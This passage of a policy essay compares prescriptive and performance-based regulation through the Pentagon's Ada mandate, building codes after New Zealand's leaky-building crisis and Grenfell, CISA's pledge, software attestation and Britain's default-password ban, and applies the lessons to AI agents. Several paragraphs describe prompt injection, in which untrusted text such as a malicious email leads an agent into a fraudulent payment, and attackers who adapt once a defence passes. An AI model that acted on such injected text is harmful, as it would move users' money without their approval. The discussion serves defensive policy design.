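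Record-keeping was also poor. When GAO's auditors asked which projects used Ada, Pentagon and service records identified 123. Within months the auditors had learned of another 75. A program's language is easy to check, but that helped little without a complete list of programs. The services also disagreed about when a project needed a waiver. Some required one for any code in another language, others only when such code exceeded a set share of the total.

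### Why the market moved away

Ada's first difficulty was that the Pentagon required it before good tools were available. Good compilers took several years to appear after the language's release in 1980, and the early ones were large, slow, unreliable and expensive. The Army spent about $33 million on its own set of Ada tools before ending the project in the mid-1980s. The Air Force started work on a complete set in 1979, cut the project back to a compiler after rising costs and delays, and received the compiler in 1987.

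By the mid-1990s Ada compilers had caught up in quality, and a free one was available, but most programmers had learned other languages. About 90,000 of America's 1.92 million professional programmers used Ada, according to an estimate that the National Research Council cites. Only six of the 53 leading computer science departments offered an Ada course. The council also looked at job advertisements in two newspapers. Ada accounted for less than 3% of the references to languages and tools, and C and C++ for more than 23% each, so a programmer worried about defence layoffs had good reason to learn C or C++ instead.

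Commercial software created a more lasting problem. In the 1970s the Pentagon had commissioned most of its software from scratch. By the 1990s a logistics system might combine a commercial database, windowing system and networking software, each with an interface designed for C. A vendor's Ada interface, if there was one, could arrive months or years after the C version and often cost more. A contractor could write its own, but that took detailed knowledge of the product and could mean more work with each new release, so the Ada rule became more expensive to follow as commercial software improved.

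### The evidence for Ada in weapons

The council still concluded that Ada was the best choice for weapons and other combat software. Its strongest comparison was a 1995 study by Zeigler of a project to build compilers and other programming tools, with more than a million lines each of Ada and C. The C code had 0.68 defects per thousand lines and the Ada code 0.10. Ada needed about 16% more lines for the same feature. Per feature, C had 5.9 times as many defects and cost 1.37 times as much. Zeigler made a good case that other explanations, such as differences in the programmers' ability or in the difficulty of the work, did not account for the gap. But the teams were stable and highly skilled, and they were not building weapons software.

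NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory compared Ada with Fortran on flight dynamics software. It first credited Ada with large savings, because Ada teams reused more of their code. Fortran teams made comparable gains when they adopted the same approach to reuse, which suggests that much of the saving came from the method rather than the language. Reuse explains the difference in defects less easily, since Ada programs continued to have fewer than half as many as Fortran programs.

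Both studies found that other factors mattered more than the language. Zeigler listed design, testing, programmers' expertise and management skill among them. Boeing, which chose Ada for its airliners without any government order, found no correlation on the 777 between a system's language and its number of problems.

The National Research Council acknowledged that the overall evidence was weak. The Ada community had collected much more data than users of C or C++, most of the figures were in companies' private databases, and organisations counted lines and defects differently. Perhaps only successful projects had reported results. The council therefore relied partly on its members' judgement, and two of the firms represented on the committee sold Ada products. Ada probably had an advantage in reliability, but its cost advantage remains unproven.

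The Pentagon could have produced better evidence. By 1988 it had spent about $201 million on three organisations promoting Ada or better software engineering, but GAO's auditors found no project designed to measure Ada's long-term savings.

### A narrower rule, or none

The council recommended keeping the requirement only for combat software, such as weapon control, electronic warfare and battle management, where few commercial products existed. It would have applied the rule to each subsystem separately, so an aircraft carrier's weapon controls would have to be in Ada but its administrative software would not. The rule would cover only subsystems that were critical or exceeded 10,000 lines, and up to 5% of a subsystem's code could be in other languages. The council admitted that it had based these thresholds on engineering judgement.

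It considered dropping the rule altogether and letting developers choose the language. It objected that bidders could then offer cheap, fragile software, and that many of the Pentagon's program staff did not know enough to reject it.

The National Research Council also told the Pentagon to spend about $15 million a year on Ada tools and training or abandon the requirement. The Pentagon was planning to cut this support from $10 million to almost nothing while still requiring projects to use the language. The council justified the spending with a deliberately cautious calculation. The Pentagon had 50 million lines of Ada in its weapons. If programmers changed 8% of them each year at $40 a line, maintenance would cost $160 million a year. Better tools and more experienced programmers might each cut that by 8%, bringing it to about $135 million (160 × 0.92 × 0.92). The $25 million saved would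 exceed the $15 million spent, though the two 8% reductions came from cost models, not from measurements of the proposed programme.

The council proposed replacing separate waivers with an architecture review. Managers of similar projects, future maintainers and users would examine the choice of language together with the requirements, the system's structure and the development plan. A major project would have to pass the review before moving to the next stage of acquisition. AT&T and Citibank already ran similar reviews. The proposal would have made a narrow design rule part of a broader management-based process and let more junior officials approve exceptions. It would also have needed many more knowledgeable reviewers, whom the Pentagon had struggled to find, although drawing them from other projects might have helped.

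Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary who had requested the study, went further than the council advised. In *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, a memorandum of 29 April, Paige (1997) ended both the requirement and the need for waivers. He directed projects to weigh lifetime costs, risks and compatibility with other systems, and to consider Ada as one option. In *Weight of 1997-04-29 Paige Memo*, policy official Linda Brown (1997) confirmed that the change took effect as soon as Paige signed the memorandum.

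Paige expected engineers to accept Ada more readily as a recommendation than as an order, according to Keller, a defence trade journalist. Ralph Crafts, an executive at an Ada vendor, told Keller that nobody had enforced the mandate, so removing it would change nothing.

### Bad design and bad administration

Many of the failures were administrative. The Pentagon imposed the rule before good compilers existed, sent waiver requests to officials who were too senior and often lacked the expertise, kept poor records, and planned to stop paying for tools that the rule depended on. It could have fixed all of these problems and kept the requirement.

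Boeing's use of Ada shows what better preparation could achieve. After choosing Ada as its preferred language in 1985, Boeing spent years evaluating compilers and sharing experience with suppliers, and wrote guidelines for using a restricted version of Ada in safety-critical work. Ada eventually made up 70% of the code developed for the 777, though even Boeing underestimated how much retraining its suppliers would need.

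Requiring one named language cut projects off from commercial products built around other languages, and the Pentagon was too small a part of the market to make vendors change. Better administration would not have solved this problem, because a faster waiver office would only have approved many exceptions for payroll, logistics and office systems. The narrower rule that the council proposed would have avoided much of the problem, but only because combat software had so few commercial alternatives.

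An architecture rule for AI agents would face the same problem if it named a particular framework or protocol that most commercial tools did not support. A rule that untrusted text must not trigger a payment would be less likely to have this problem, because developers could meet it with products they already use. It would still need a process for exceptions. Developers of agents that have to act on what outsiders tell them, like the one handling the travel refund, could request many exceptions, and each request would need a reviewer who understands the system. A regulator that received only a few requests would need to inspect some agents before concluding that developers were complying.

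### Ada after the mandate

The Pentagon closed its Ada office in 1998. Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998) reported that official policy now put all languages "on equal footing" and that the department was increasingly turning to C and C++, which were cheaper.

Ada survived in a smaller market. In *Ada business rebounds in post-mandate software world* (Keller, 2000), vendors reported growth, and several thought the end of the mandate had helped by removing resentment. One company said its Ada business was growing by 40 to 50% a year, but some of that growth came from customers that competitors had abandoned, so it is weak evidence of demand for the language overall.

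The US government now recommends Ada again, as one of several memory-safe languages. AdaCore's *Ada and Rust are highlighted by the NSA and CISA* (2025) points to Ada's inclusion in the agencies' guidance. AdaCore, which sells Ada tools, also says that more American aerospace and defence programmes are choosing Ada, its close relative SPARK, or Rust (Unmanned Systems Technology, *AdaCore reports increased adoption of memory safe programming languages*, 2026). The company attributes this partly to regulatory pressure to move away from C and C++, which the Pentagon turned to when it dropped its Ada requirement.

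## Building codes and the choice between prescribing designs and results

A building code sets legal requirements for designing and constructing buildings, covering matters such as structural strength, fire and damp. Most codes include an equivalence clause, which the Pentagon's Ada policy lacked. They also rely on local offices whose staff examine the plans and the work before anyone may use the building, and the Pentagon never set up such offices.

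### From a model code to an occupied building

In the United States, private bodies write most of the text of building codes. The best known is the International Code Council, a nonprofit whose 50,000 members included architects, engineers, builders, manufacturers and elected officials, according to Fine Homebuilding's *How it works code changes* (2012). The council publishes fifteen model codes, which have no legal force until a state, county or city adopts them. All fifty states have done so, according to the council's *The International Codes (I-Codes)*.

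The adopting law is usually short. It cites the title and edition of the model code and prints only the local changes, as the International Code Council's *Code Adoption FAQ* explains. The model code refers to separate technical standards, such as methods for testing materials, and these become part of local law to the extent that the code refers to them. A committee of specialists can therefore write a test that binds a town's builders even if the town council has never discussed it.

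The council revises its codes every three years and receives about 2,000 proposals each time. The timetable for the 2027 editions has committee hearings on one group of codes in 2024 and on another in 2025, then a joint hearing on public comments in 2026 (PHCPPros, *The International Code Council's new code development process*). Many provisions began as responses to disasters. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, mentions the Iroquois Theater fire of 1903, which killed 602 people in Chicago, and the Cocoanut Grove nightclub fire of 1942, which killed 492 in Boston.

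Building approval begins when the owner sends drawings to the local building department. A plan reviewer compares them with the code and issues a permit. Inspectors then visit at set stages to see work before later work hides it. For example, they check steel reinforcement before the builder pours concrete over it, and a wall's frame before boards cover it. After a final inspection, the department issues a certificate of occupancy, and nobody may lawfully move in before then.

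Inspectors cannot test every door and sheet of plasterboard themselves, so they rely on independent laboratories. A laboratory tests a sample, publishes a listing that describes exactly what it tested, and revisits the factory to check that the manufacturer is still making the same product.

### One wall, two routes

A building code might require a wall with a two-hour fire rating between two parts of a building. The wall divides the building into compartments, so that if a fire starts on one side, people on the other have time to escape and firefighters have time to arrive.

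The rating comes from a furnace test. A laboratory builds a section of the wall and heats one side on a fixed schedule, with the furnace reaching about 930°C after an hour and 1,010°C after two. In the standard American test, flames must not get through, and the average temperature on the other side must not rise by more than about 140°C. The laboratory also sprays a heated specimen with a fire hose to see whether it holds together.

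An architect who takes the prescribed route picks a listed design, such as steel studs with two layers of fire-resistant plasterboard on each side. The plan reviewer checks the drawing against the listing. On site, an inspector counts the layers, checks the screws, and looks for unsealed holes where pipes and cables pass through. None of them has to predict how a fire would behave, because the laboratory has already tested the design.

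Now suppose the architect wants a glass wall. Ordinary toughened glass would soon break in a fire, so an engineer proposes sprinklers that keep a film of water running down it. The equivalence clause allows this if the building department agrees that the result is at least as fire-resistant as the prescribed wall. The engineer might submit furnace tests of the wet glass, calculations of the water supply, and a plan to keep blinds and furniture from blocking the spray, all of which the official has to judge. Even if the glass survives two hours in the furnace, the test does not measure the risk that the pump will fail, which the plasterboard wall does not have.

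Equivalence is harder to judge for a whole building than for one wall. May describes a code from the National Fire Protection Association, another American code-writing body, that requires engineers to evaluate a design against eight fire scenarios. Computer models can predict how each fire might spread, but critics point out that deaths also depend on how people react, which is hard to predict. Officials are also reluctant to say how many deaths would be acceptable. In a survey of officials who help write codes, only 20% were comfortable specifying a number.

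American building codes mostly prescribe designs, though they allow alternatives that are shown to be equivalent. A performance code instead writes a goal into law. The government then publishes a design that is "deemed to satisfy" the goal, and a builder who follows it needs no further proof. Anyone who wants to build differently must show that their design also meets the goal. New Zealand and England both adopted versions of this system, and both later had disasters involving the outside walls of buildings.

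### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced prescriptive rules with a performance code, which took effect at the start of 1993. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the change was meant to encourage innovation and efficiency. According to the trade magazine *Building*, it followed heavy pressure from construction companies that wanted to cut costs.

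New Zealand law required roofs and exterior walls to "prevent the penetration of water that could cause undue dampness" or damage. Builders could follow a deemed-to-satisfy design, called an Acceptable Solution, or propose a different one, called an Alternative Solution. Local councils and private certifiers could approve an alternative if they were "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that it complied.

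During the 1990s, buyers and developers began to favour a Mediterranean style with flat plastered walls, balconies and little or no roof overhang. Builders often made the walls from large coated panels fixed to a timber frame. Traditional walls were designed to let out any water that got in, but the new panels trapped water that got behind them, usually at a joint or window. Much of the timber was untreated, and some frames rotted within two years.

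Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002) investigated leaks in buildings for the national regulator, the Building Industry Authority, in *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*. Their best data came from a survey firm's inspections of 287 houses for prospective buyers. About 60% of the houses let in unacceptable amounts of water, though critics considered the sample unrepresentative.

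Their account of how the walls gained approval is the most useful part for anyone drafting an equivalence clause. The official method for verifying that a house's windows, doors and cladding kept water out was nine lines long and mostly referred to a standard test. Councils lacked the expertise to judge new cladding, so they relied on appraisals, mainly from BRANZ, the country's building research association. BRANZ had appraised about 26 cladding systems, but Hunn and colleagues knew of no specific test of whether water got through the walls. The appraisals drew heavily on suppliers' own literature. They also certified compliance only if builders installed and maintained the product as the certificate described, and poor installation was a large part of the problem.

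A stricter official accreditation existed, but the Authority had granted only 11, none for cladding. Manufacturers called the process slow and expensive, and they had little reason to go through it when councils accepted an ordinary appraisal.

The law also didn't require anyone to inspect a building during construction. Hunn and colleagues found little evidence that inspectors checked flashings, the strips that direct water away from joints, before the panels covered them. Some councils judged their staff by how many consents they issued and how quickly. Inspectors put more effort into structural strength, where the official documents gave detailed prescriptions and criteria, and were reluctant to apply the vague rules on damp. Developers could also choose between the council and a private certifier, which May says contributed to a "race to the bottom" in approval standards.

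The first estimate of the cost was far too low. Hunn and colleagues assumed that builders put up 1,200 to 2,400 apartments a year with the suspect cladding, that half would need repairs, and that each repair would cost NZ$20,000. That came to $12–24 million a year, or $120–240 million over a decade. PricewaterhouseCoopers later estimated the total liability at $11.3 billion (quoted in Zuccollo and Hensen, *Weathertight buildings*, 2012). The later estimate covered houses as well as apartments, and repairs had proved much more expensive. Officials' consensus was that about 42,000 homes had failed or would fail, roughly one in eight of those built between 1992 and 2005. An expert panel that included a home owners' association put the number at 89,000 and the cost at almost $23 billion, according to Building Today's *Weathertightness*, though the official report called this "the extreme view".

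May does not blame the leaks solely on the performance code, since similar walls leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes. The difference was how quickly the authorities reacted. Vancouver suspended most use of one such cladding system in 1996, and North Carolina required internal drainage in it from 1997. In New Zealand the problem began to show in the mid-1990s and grew until 2002. *Weathertight buildings and performance-based regulation* points to weak feedback from the local authorities implementing the code.

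A contributor to Building Today defends the code on different grounds, arguing that no leaky building complied with it. This may well be true, but it is a weak defence, because a rule does not protect the buyer if officials can recognise a breach only after the frame has rotted.

Some evidence also favours familiar designs. Hunn and colleagues noted that houses built in large numbers from tried and tested plans generally did not have the leaks found in one-off houses and apartment blocks. The mass-built houses were also simpler in shape, which may explain part of the difference.

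Parliament replaced the regime with the Building Act 2004, which *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes as still performance-based but more conservative. The new system added licensing for builders and accreditation for the councils that approve their work. The revised Acceptable Solution for damp scored a design's risk and required a drained cavity behind the cladding where the risk was high. This kept the goal in law but made the prescribed design much more detailed. Leaks continued, and BRANZ's *Industry perceptions* (2020) cites several studies that found them in houses less than ten years old.

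### Grenfell Tower and the return to prescription

Early on 14 June 2017, a fire that began in one flat spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a high-rise block in west London. It killed 72 people and was Britain's worst residential fire since the Second World War, according to Specification Online's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report* (2024). A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in panels with a polyethylene core between two thin aluminium sheets. In its first report, in October 2019, the public inquiry found that the burning polyethylene was the main reason the fire spread so fast.

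English law already had a performance rule for this. The outside walls of a building had to "adequately resist the spread of fire", and the Inquiry concluded that Grenfell's had not. Official guidance, Approved Document B, suggested ways of meeting the rule. The guidance was weaker than a deemed-to-satisfy design, because following it was evidence of compliance but not a guarantee. Many in the industry nevertheless treated it as the law.

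The guidance accepted a Class 0 rating for the outer surface of tall buildings. The rating was based on small-scale tests that mainly measured how a product's surface reacted to flame, so a panel with a metal face could earn it even if its core was highly flammable. In 2001, a large-scale government-commissioned test of panels with this kind of core ended in a violent fire. The Inquiry's second report, in September 2024, found that the responsible department neither published the result nor tightened the guidance.

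Manufacturers also manipulated the evidence. The Inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the panels and insulation. Celotex, which made most of the insulation on the tower, passed a large-scale test in 2014 by adding fire-resistant boards to the test wall, then did not mention the boards in its marketing. Arconic, which made the panels, concealed how much worse they performed when folded into the box shape used at Grenfell. The body that certified the panels depended on manufacturers for its income, and the Inquiry criticised it for failing to manage that conflict of interest. The local council's building control department, which should have caught the problem, did not examine the design properly.

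In December 2018, before either report came out, the government banned combustible materials, with some exceptions, from the outside walls of new residential buildings, hospitals and care homes in England with a floor at least 18 metres above the ground. An inspector now checks whether each material in such a wall belongs to one of the two best European fire classes, instead of judging whether the wall "adequately" resists fire.

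The ban is much easier to check than the rule it supplements, but less flexible. It largely excludes structural timber from these walls, even if an engineer could show that a particular timber wall was safe. It also depends on materials being classified honestly. A manufacturer that misled a laboratory about a wall system could also mislead one about a single material, although a simpler test offers fewer ways to cheat.

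The two disasters offer different lessons for choosing between types of rule. New Zealand set a vague goal and had almost no way to check whether buildings met it. England had more detailed guidance, but some of the detail was wrong, and it reassured people who should have checked more carefully. How well a prescribed design works depends on the quality of the tests behind it and on whether officials are willing to change it when a test goes badly.

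### What codes cost and whom they favour

Builders have long complained that codes make housing more expensive. In a 1998 survey by the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), an American trade body, members attributed 10% of the cost of a typical new home to unnecessary regulation, delays and fees. That figure is the opinion of people who stand to gain from lighter rules, and it covers much more than building codes. New Zealand's government made a narrower estimate, that its post-crisis reforms would add about 3% to the cost of a new house, according to Good Returns' *Govt announces building law changes* (2003).

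That 3% would probably have been cheap if it had prevented most of the leaks. Hunn and colleagues' figures put the average cost of building a new home at about $138,000, so the reforms would have added roughly $4,100. The expert panel estimated that replacing a leaky home's cladding cost $300,000 on average. On those numbers, the reforms would pay for themselves if they saved about one house in seventy. The figures come from different years, but even if the reforms cost twice as much, they would need to save only about one house in thirty-five, compared with the one in eight that failed.

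Codes can also protect established products, because the maker of a new one must wait for the next revision or persuade officials one building at a time. Designers told Hunn and colleagues that vague guidance made it hard to get alternatives approved, which pushed them towards the published designs even when something cheaper would do. The same equivalence clause also seems to have let through a very bad idea in cladding, where the investigators found that approval had become too easy.

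Existing firms can also benefit by influencing the text of the codes. The International Code Council says vested financial interests cannot influence its codes, and it leaves the final vote to government officials. But NAHB's *Code Development* encourages home builders to cultivate those officials, make sure they are eligible to vote, and share the association's voting resource with them. This lobbying is legitimate and doesn't prove that builders got what they wanted, but it makes the council's claim hard to accept as stated.

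Large firms would still have an advantage under performance rules. May notes that they might be better able to develop alternative designs, since they can afford the engineers and tests.

### What agent software has and lacks

A furnace test is informative because fire does not adapt to walls that have passed it. A laboratory could not certify a model's resistance to prompt injection in the same way, because attackers change their methods after a defense passes, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests showed. A harness that blocks payment calls could be tested more like a wall. A regulator could make "untrusted text must not be able to trigger a payment" the legal goal and publish such a block as a deemed-to-satisfy design.

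Building codes also work better when technology changes slowly. Pundit's *Failing to Regulate for Death, Destruction and Waste* suggests that technological change in New Zealand building sped up around the time standards began to slip, as the government eased import controls and other restrictions. Developers may replace the model inside an agent several times during one three-year code cycle. Rules about permissions might last longer than rules about models, but the committee maintaining them would need to revise them faster than the International Code Council revises its codes.

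No local office issues permits for AI agents, and no established profession inspects them. New Zealand's experience with building codes suggests that creating inspection jobs is not enough, because inspectors there needed no specific qualification and had little time. The Wales Centre for Public Policy's *International review of regulatory models for building safety* concludes that exactly how a regulator is organised may matter less than whether it has the resources to monitor, collect data and impose sanctions.

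Software is easier to inspect than buildings in one respect, because copies of a program are identical and one careful inspection could cover thousands of them, whereas different workers build each wall anew. But once customers connect their own tools and change the permissions, the copies differ and one inspection no longer covers them all. A sound design is then most likely to go wrong in the customer's installation, as it is on a building site.

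Licensing and liability are meant to catch problems that inspectors miss. In 2002 New Zealand regulated electricians and plumbers but not builders. Its two builders' associations had about 3,700 members, while at least 16,000 other firms and individuals worked as builders. Similarly, no one needs a licence to connect an AI agent to a company's bank account.

Liability failed many New Zealand owners because the firms responsible had disappeared. In extracts from Hunn's investigation edited by Laxon for the New Zealand Herald, the investigators describe developers who avoided claims by liquidating their companies after finishing a project. They thought a compulsory guarantee scheme, which the drafters of the 1991 reforms had proposed but the government dropped, would have solved much of the problem. Owners could still sue the councils. Palmer's *Local Authority Liability in New Zealand for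 Defective Homes* explains that New Zealand's courts, unlike Britain's, held councils liable for such losses. It is far from settled who should pay when a malicious email causes an AI agent to make a fraudulent transfer. The candidates include the model's developer, the company that built the harness and the customer who set the permissions.

An equivalence clause for agents would be especially hard to apply. A developer might offer a second AI model that screens payment requests, and argue that it is as safe as blocking the requests and much more useful. Judging that claim would require someone who understands both the system and how attackers adapt. Like New Zealand's councils, a regulator without such people would have little to go on except a supplier's certificate.

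## Pledges, purchasing rules and a ban on default passwords

Software has no equivalent of a building department, so governments that want safer software have relied on other methods. The weakest is a public promise, such as the pledge that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, began collecting from software companies in 2024. Purchasing rules are stronger, and for a time US agencies were supposed to use software only if its maker had signed a statement about how it was developed. Britain went furthest, with a law that bans shared default passwords on smart devices.

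### A pledge with seven goals

CISA launched its pledge in May 2024 with 68 companies. It covers software sold to organisations, and CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* sets out seven goals:

1. Get more customers to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.
2. Reduce the use of default passwords that every copy of a product shares.
3. Reduce one or more whole classes of vulnerability.
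4. Get more customers to install security patches.
5. Publish a policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws without fear of legal action.
6. Publish accurate records of vulnerabilities, including the type of coding error behind each one.
7. Give customers evidence, such as activity logs, that would help them detect a break-in.

Signers promise to work in good faith towards these goals over one year. The fifth goal is a specific task with a deadline, but for most of the others the company decides how to pursue the goal and how to measure progress. For the third, it also chooses which class of vulnerability to work on. It might use parameterised queries throughout its products to prevent SQL injection, or publish a memory-safety roadmap. The pledge therefore includes a lot of design advice, but a company can honour it without adopting any particular design.

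According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's original version of the pledge contained firmer commitments, but industry executives pushed back because they thought the agency was trying to regulate software security.

### What the signers reported

Within six months, 248 companies had signed the pledge, and by April 2025 about 300 had, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). The security firm Bright Defense counted 367 on CISA's list in June 2026 (*CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, 2026).

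Far fewer showed what they had done. Halfway through the first year, Jack Cable, who helped run the programme, estimated that about 15 reports contained concrete, measurable progress (The Record, *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*). CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed ten companies in June 2025, a month after the first 68 companies' year had ended, so at most 15% of those 68 were listed.

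The list was probably incomplete, since Cable had already counted more reports than that. He had hoped the page would pressure companies by making missing reports obvious, but a customer looking at an incomplete list could not tell whether a company had done nothing or CISA had overlooked its report.

Cable also said that CISA could track vulnerability records and disclosure policies from public data, but had no single source of data on default passwords or whole classes of vulnerability, so for those it relied on what companies published about themselves. This is a serious weakness, because those two goals come closest to design rules. CISA did not verify compliance or plan to remove companies that failed to make progress. Cable wanted a civil-society organisation to judge progress independently, but no such evaluation seems to have appeared. It would have been difficult, since Bright Defense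 points out that signers could use different measures and cover different products.

Some of the reported changes were substantial. Fortinet, which makes network security equipment, began requiring customers to receive automatic security updates, and the data company Snowflake said it would block sign-ins that used only a password by November 2025. It is hard to know how much the pledge contributed to these changes. Snowflake had its own strong reason to act, because thieves had used stolen passwords to break into many of its customers' accounts in 2024. CISA also welcomed companies that already met the goals when they signed. Cable's more modest claim, that the pledge helped companies make incremental improvements faster, is plausible.

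The programme has since lost much of its capacity. Cable left at the end of the Biden administration, and its other two leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned in April 2025. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) describes sweeping cuts to CISA's staff and funding. The agency still promotes the idea. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a review, published by CISA in August, which found that 41.5% of the entries in the agency's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belonged to types that had appeared nearly every year since 2019 on a list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. This figure cannot show whether the pledge worked, because the catalogue includes old products and companies that never signed.

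In November 2026 the two former leaders started a nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute. Its work includes measuring the state of software security, according to *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026). Without such measurement, nobody can say whether signers' products became safer than everyone else's.

### A signature as a condition of sale

The purchasing rules began as a response to the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to network software that many federal agencies used. In May 2021 President Biden issued Executive Order 14028, in which he called for standards for secure software development and told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, to make agencies follow them.

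In September 2022, OMB's memorandum M-22-18 required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from a software producer before using its products. A self-attestation is a supplier's signed statement that it meets a requirement, made without outside inspection. In June 2023, memorandum M-23-16 delayed the deadlines and exempted some software, including free products such as web browsers. CISA released a common form in March 2024, which agencies were to collect for critical software by that June and for other covered software by September.

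The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign the form. It contained four main statements:

1. The company developed and built the software in secure environments.
2. It made a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy.
3. It kept records of where the software's components came from.
4. It used automated tools or similar processes to look for vulnerabilities.

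All four concern how a company works and cover very little of the finished product's design. A supplier could sign truthfully and still sell an email assistant that lets any stranger's message trigger a payment.

Suppliers ordinarily just signed the statements, and in most cases nobody checked them. An agency could ask for supporting documents, and a supplier could choose to have an approved outside assessor examine its practices.

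President Biden tried to add inspection in January 2025, days before leaving office. Executive Order 14144 called for contract terms that would require suppliers to send CISA evidence along with their attestations. CISA would check a sample of the attestations, the National Cyber Director would publish the results, and those that failed could go to the Attorney General. In June 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14306 deleted these provisions before the contract terms had taken effect.

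The common requirement ended on 23 January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). In it, OMB's director, Vought, rescinded both earlier memoranda, writing that the policy had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and neglected insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form, and they may write contracts that entitle them to a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move towards requirements that each agency tailors for itself.

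Vought complained that the requirement mostly generated paperwork, which is the usual complaint about management-based rules. He may have been right, since nobody had shown that the form made software safer. But the memorandum cites no evidence that the form diverted money from security, and the requirement had applied in full for only about 16 months. The government abandoned self-attestation without testing whether checking a sample of the forms would make it work.

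Agencies now have to do more of the work themselves, and some are badly prepared for it. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) examined whether 22 agencies had listed their networked devices, a task due by September 2024. Two years later, 15 had established an inventory, 11 were maintaining one and 10 had recorded all the required details, but only seven had done all three. No agency had reported a waiver from the security rules for these devices. The lack of waivers could mean, as with the Pentagon's Ada requirement, that everyone was complying, but the incomplete inventories make it more likely that agencies didn't know what they had.

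### What a false statement can cost

A signature that nobody checks can still have consequences under the False Claims Act. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, which gives employees a reason to report what an outside inspector would struggle to find.

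In July 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle such a case. The Justice Department alleged that between 2016 and 2023 the company sold agencies machines whose software had security vulnerabilities, while falsely claiming that the software met cybersecurity standards. The government did not need to show that anyone had broken into a machine. A former Illumina employee had brought the case and received $1.9 million. The settlement included no finding of liability, and the payment was about 0.2% of the company's annual revenue.

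The Illumina case did not depend on CISA's form, and the False Claims Act still applies now that the common requirement has ended. Any contract can include a statement that becomes expensive for the supplier if it is false. The wording strongly affects how easily the government can prove that. If a supplier promises to follow good security practices, lawyers can argue for years over whether it did. If it promises that an agent cannot pay anyone the user has not approved, one recorded payment to an unapproved recipient could prove the statement false, although the government would still have to show that the supplier knew or should have checked.

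### Britain's ban on default passwords

An attacker who learns a shared default password can sign in to every unit whose owner has not changed it. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying about 60 common factory logins.

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act came into force on 29 April 2024. It applies to consumer products that can connect to the internet or a network. Security Affairs, a security news site, lists televisions, doorbells, baby monitors and phones among them. Manufacturers must publish a way to report security flaws and say how long a product will receive security updates. They must also ensure that each password is unique to the device or chosen by the user. Unique passwords must not follow a simple sequence, such as "password1" and "password2", or be obviously related to public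 information such as the device's network address.

An inspector can test the main rule by buying two cameras of the same model, setting them up, and trying the first camera's factory password on the second. If it works, the manufacturer has broken the law. The test needs no source code or help from the manufacturer, and two inspectors would almost always agree on the result. Detecting a predictable pattern is harder. The inspector might spot a simple sequence by buying a few more cameras, but may need the manufacturer's documents if the passwords come from a hidden formula.

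CISA defines default passwords in nearly the same way, as universally shared passwords present by default across a product. The British rule is easier to enforce mainly because a regulator is responsible for checking individual products and can punish a breach. CISA could have bought products and run the same test, but the pledge did not give it that role.

The rule is also easy to meet. A manufacturer can print a random password on each device's label or require the owner to create one during setup. Because the law bans one bad design and leaves the alternatives open, it is far less likely to become outdated than a rule that requires a particular product or language. Its benefits are narrow, however. Owners can still choose weak passwords, and even a camera with a strong password may have a memory error that lets an attacker in.

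The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and a continuing breach can cost a further £20,000 a day. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the law, and said in early 2024 that it would take a risk-based approach (Mishcon de Reya's *New connectable products regime* (2024)). Any fine it has issued over a default password has attracted little attention. Manufacturers may have complied because it was cheap, the regulator may have dealt with breaches through private warnings, or nobody may have looked very hard for breaches. An inexpensive published survey of devices on sale would show whether manufacturers have complied.

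Other governments have adopted similar rules. Australia's security standards for smart devices closely follow the British regulations, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs. California passed its password rule for connected devices before Britain did, in 2018, and it took effect in 2020.

The rule that untrusted text must not trigger a payment would be harder to test than the password ban, because an inspector would have to examine the harness. But a rule about default settings could work much like the password ban. For example, a regulator could require that a newly installed agent be unable to make payments until the user turns that feature on and names the permitted recipients. Anyone with a copy of the product could check this in a few minutes. However, users might switch everything on during setup, just as they choose bad passwords.

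### What agencies require of AI suppliers

Federal purchasing rules for AI mostly address problems other than agent architecture. OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-22 directs agencies to protect government data, avoid dependence on a single vendor and monitor how the AI systems they buy perform. In December 2025 OMB issued M-26-04, which implements an executive order on "unbiased AI principles". It requires agencies buying large language models to use contract terms that oblige the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must also obtain documents from the supplier, such as an acceptable use policy and a model summary.

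Neither memorandum requires suppliers to separate the part of an agent that reads untrusted text from the part that can act, or sets a standard limit on an agent's tools. An agency could add either requirement to its contracts, and M-26-05 leaves it free to set its own security terms. Agencies can also draw on security guidance written for agents, but it binds a supplier only if a contract includes it.

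M-26-04 shows that the government is willing to use contracts to influence how AI products behave. The performance rule it chose will be hard to check, because two reviewers could easily disagree about whether an answer is neutral. They would be much more likely to agree on whether an agent's payment tool was switched off.

### How far a large buyer can move a market

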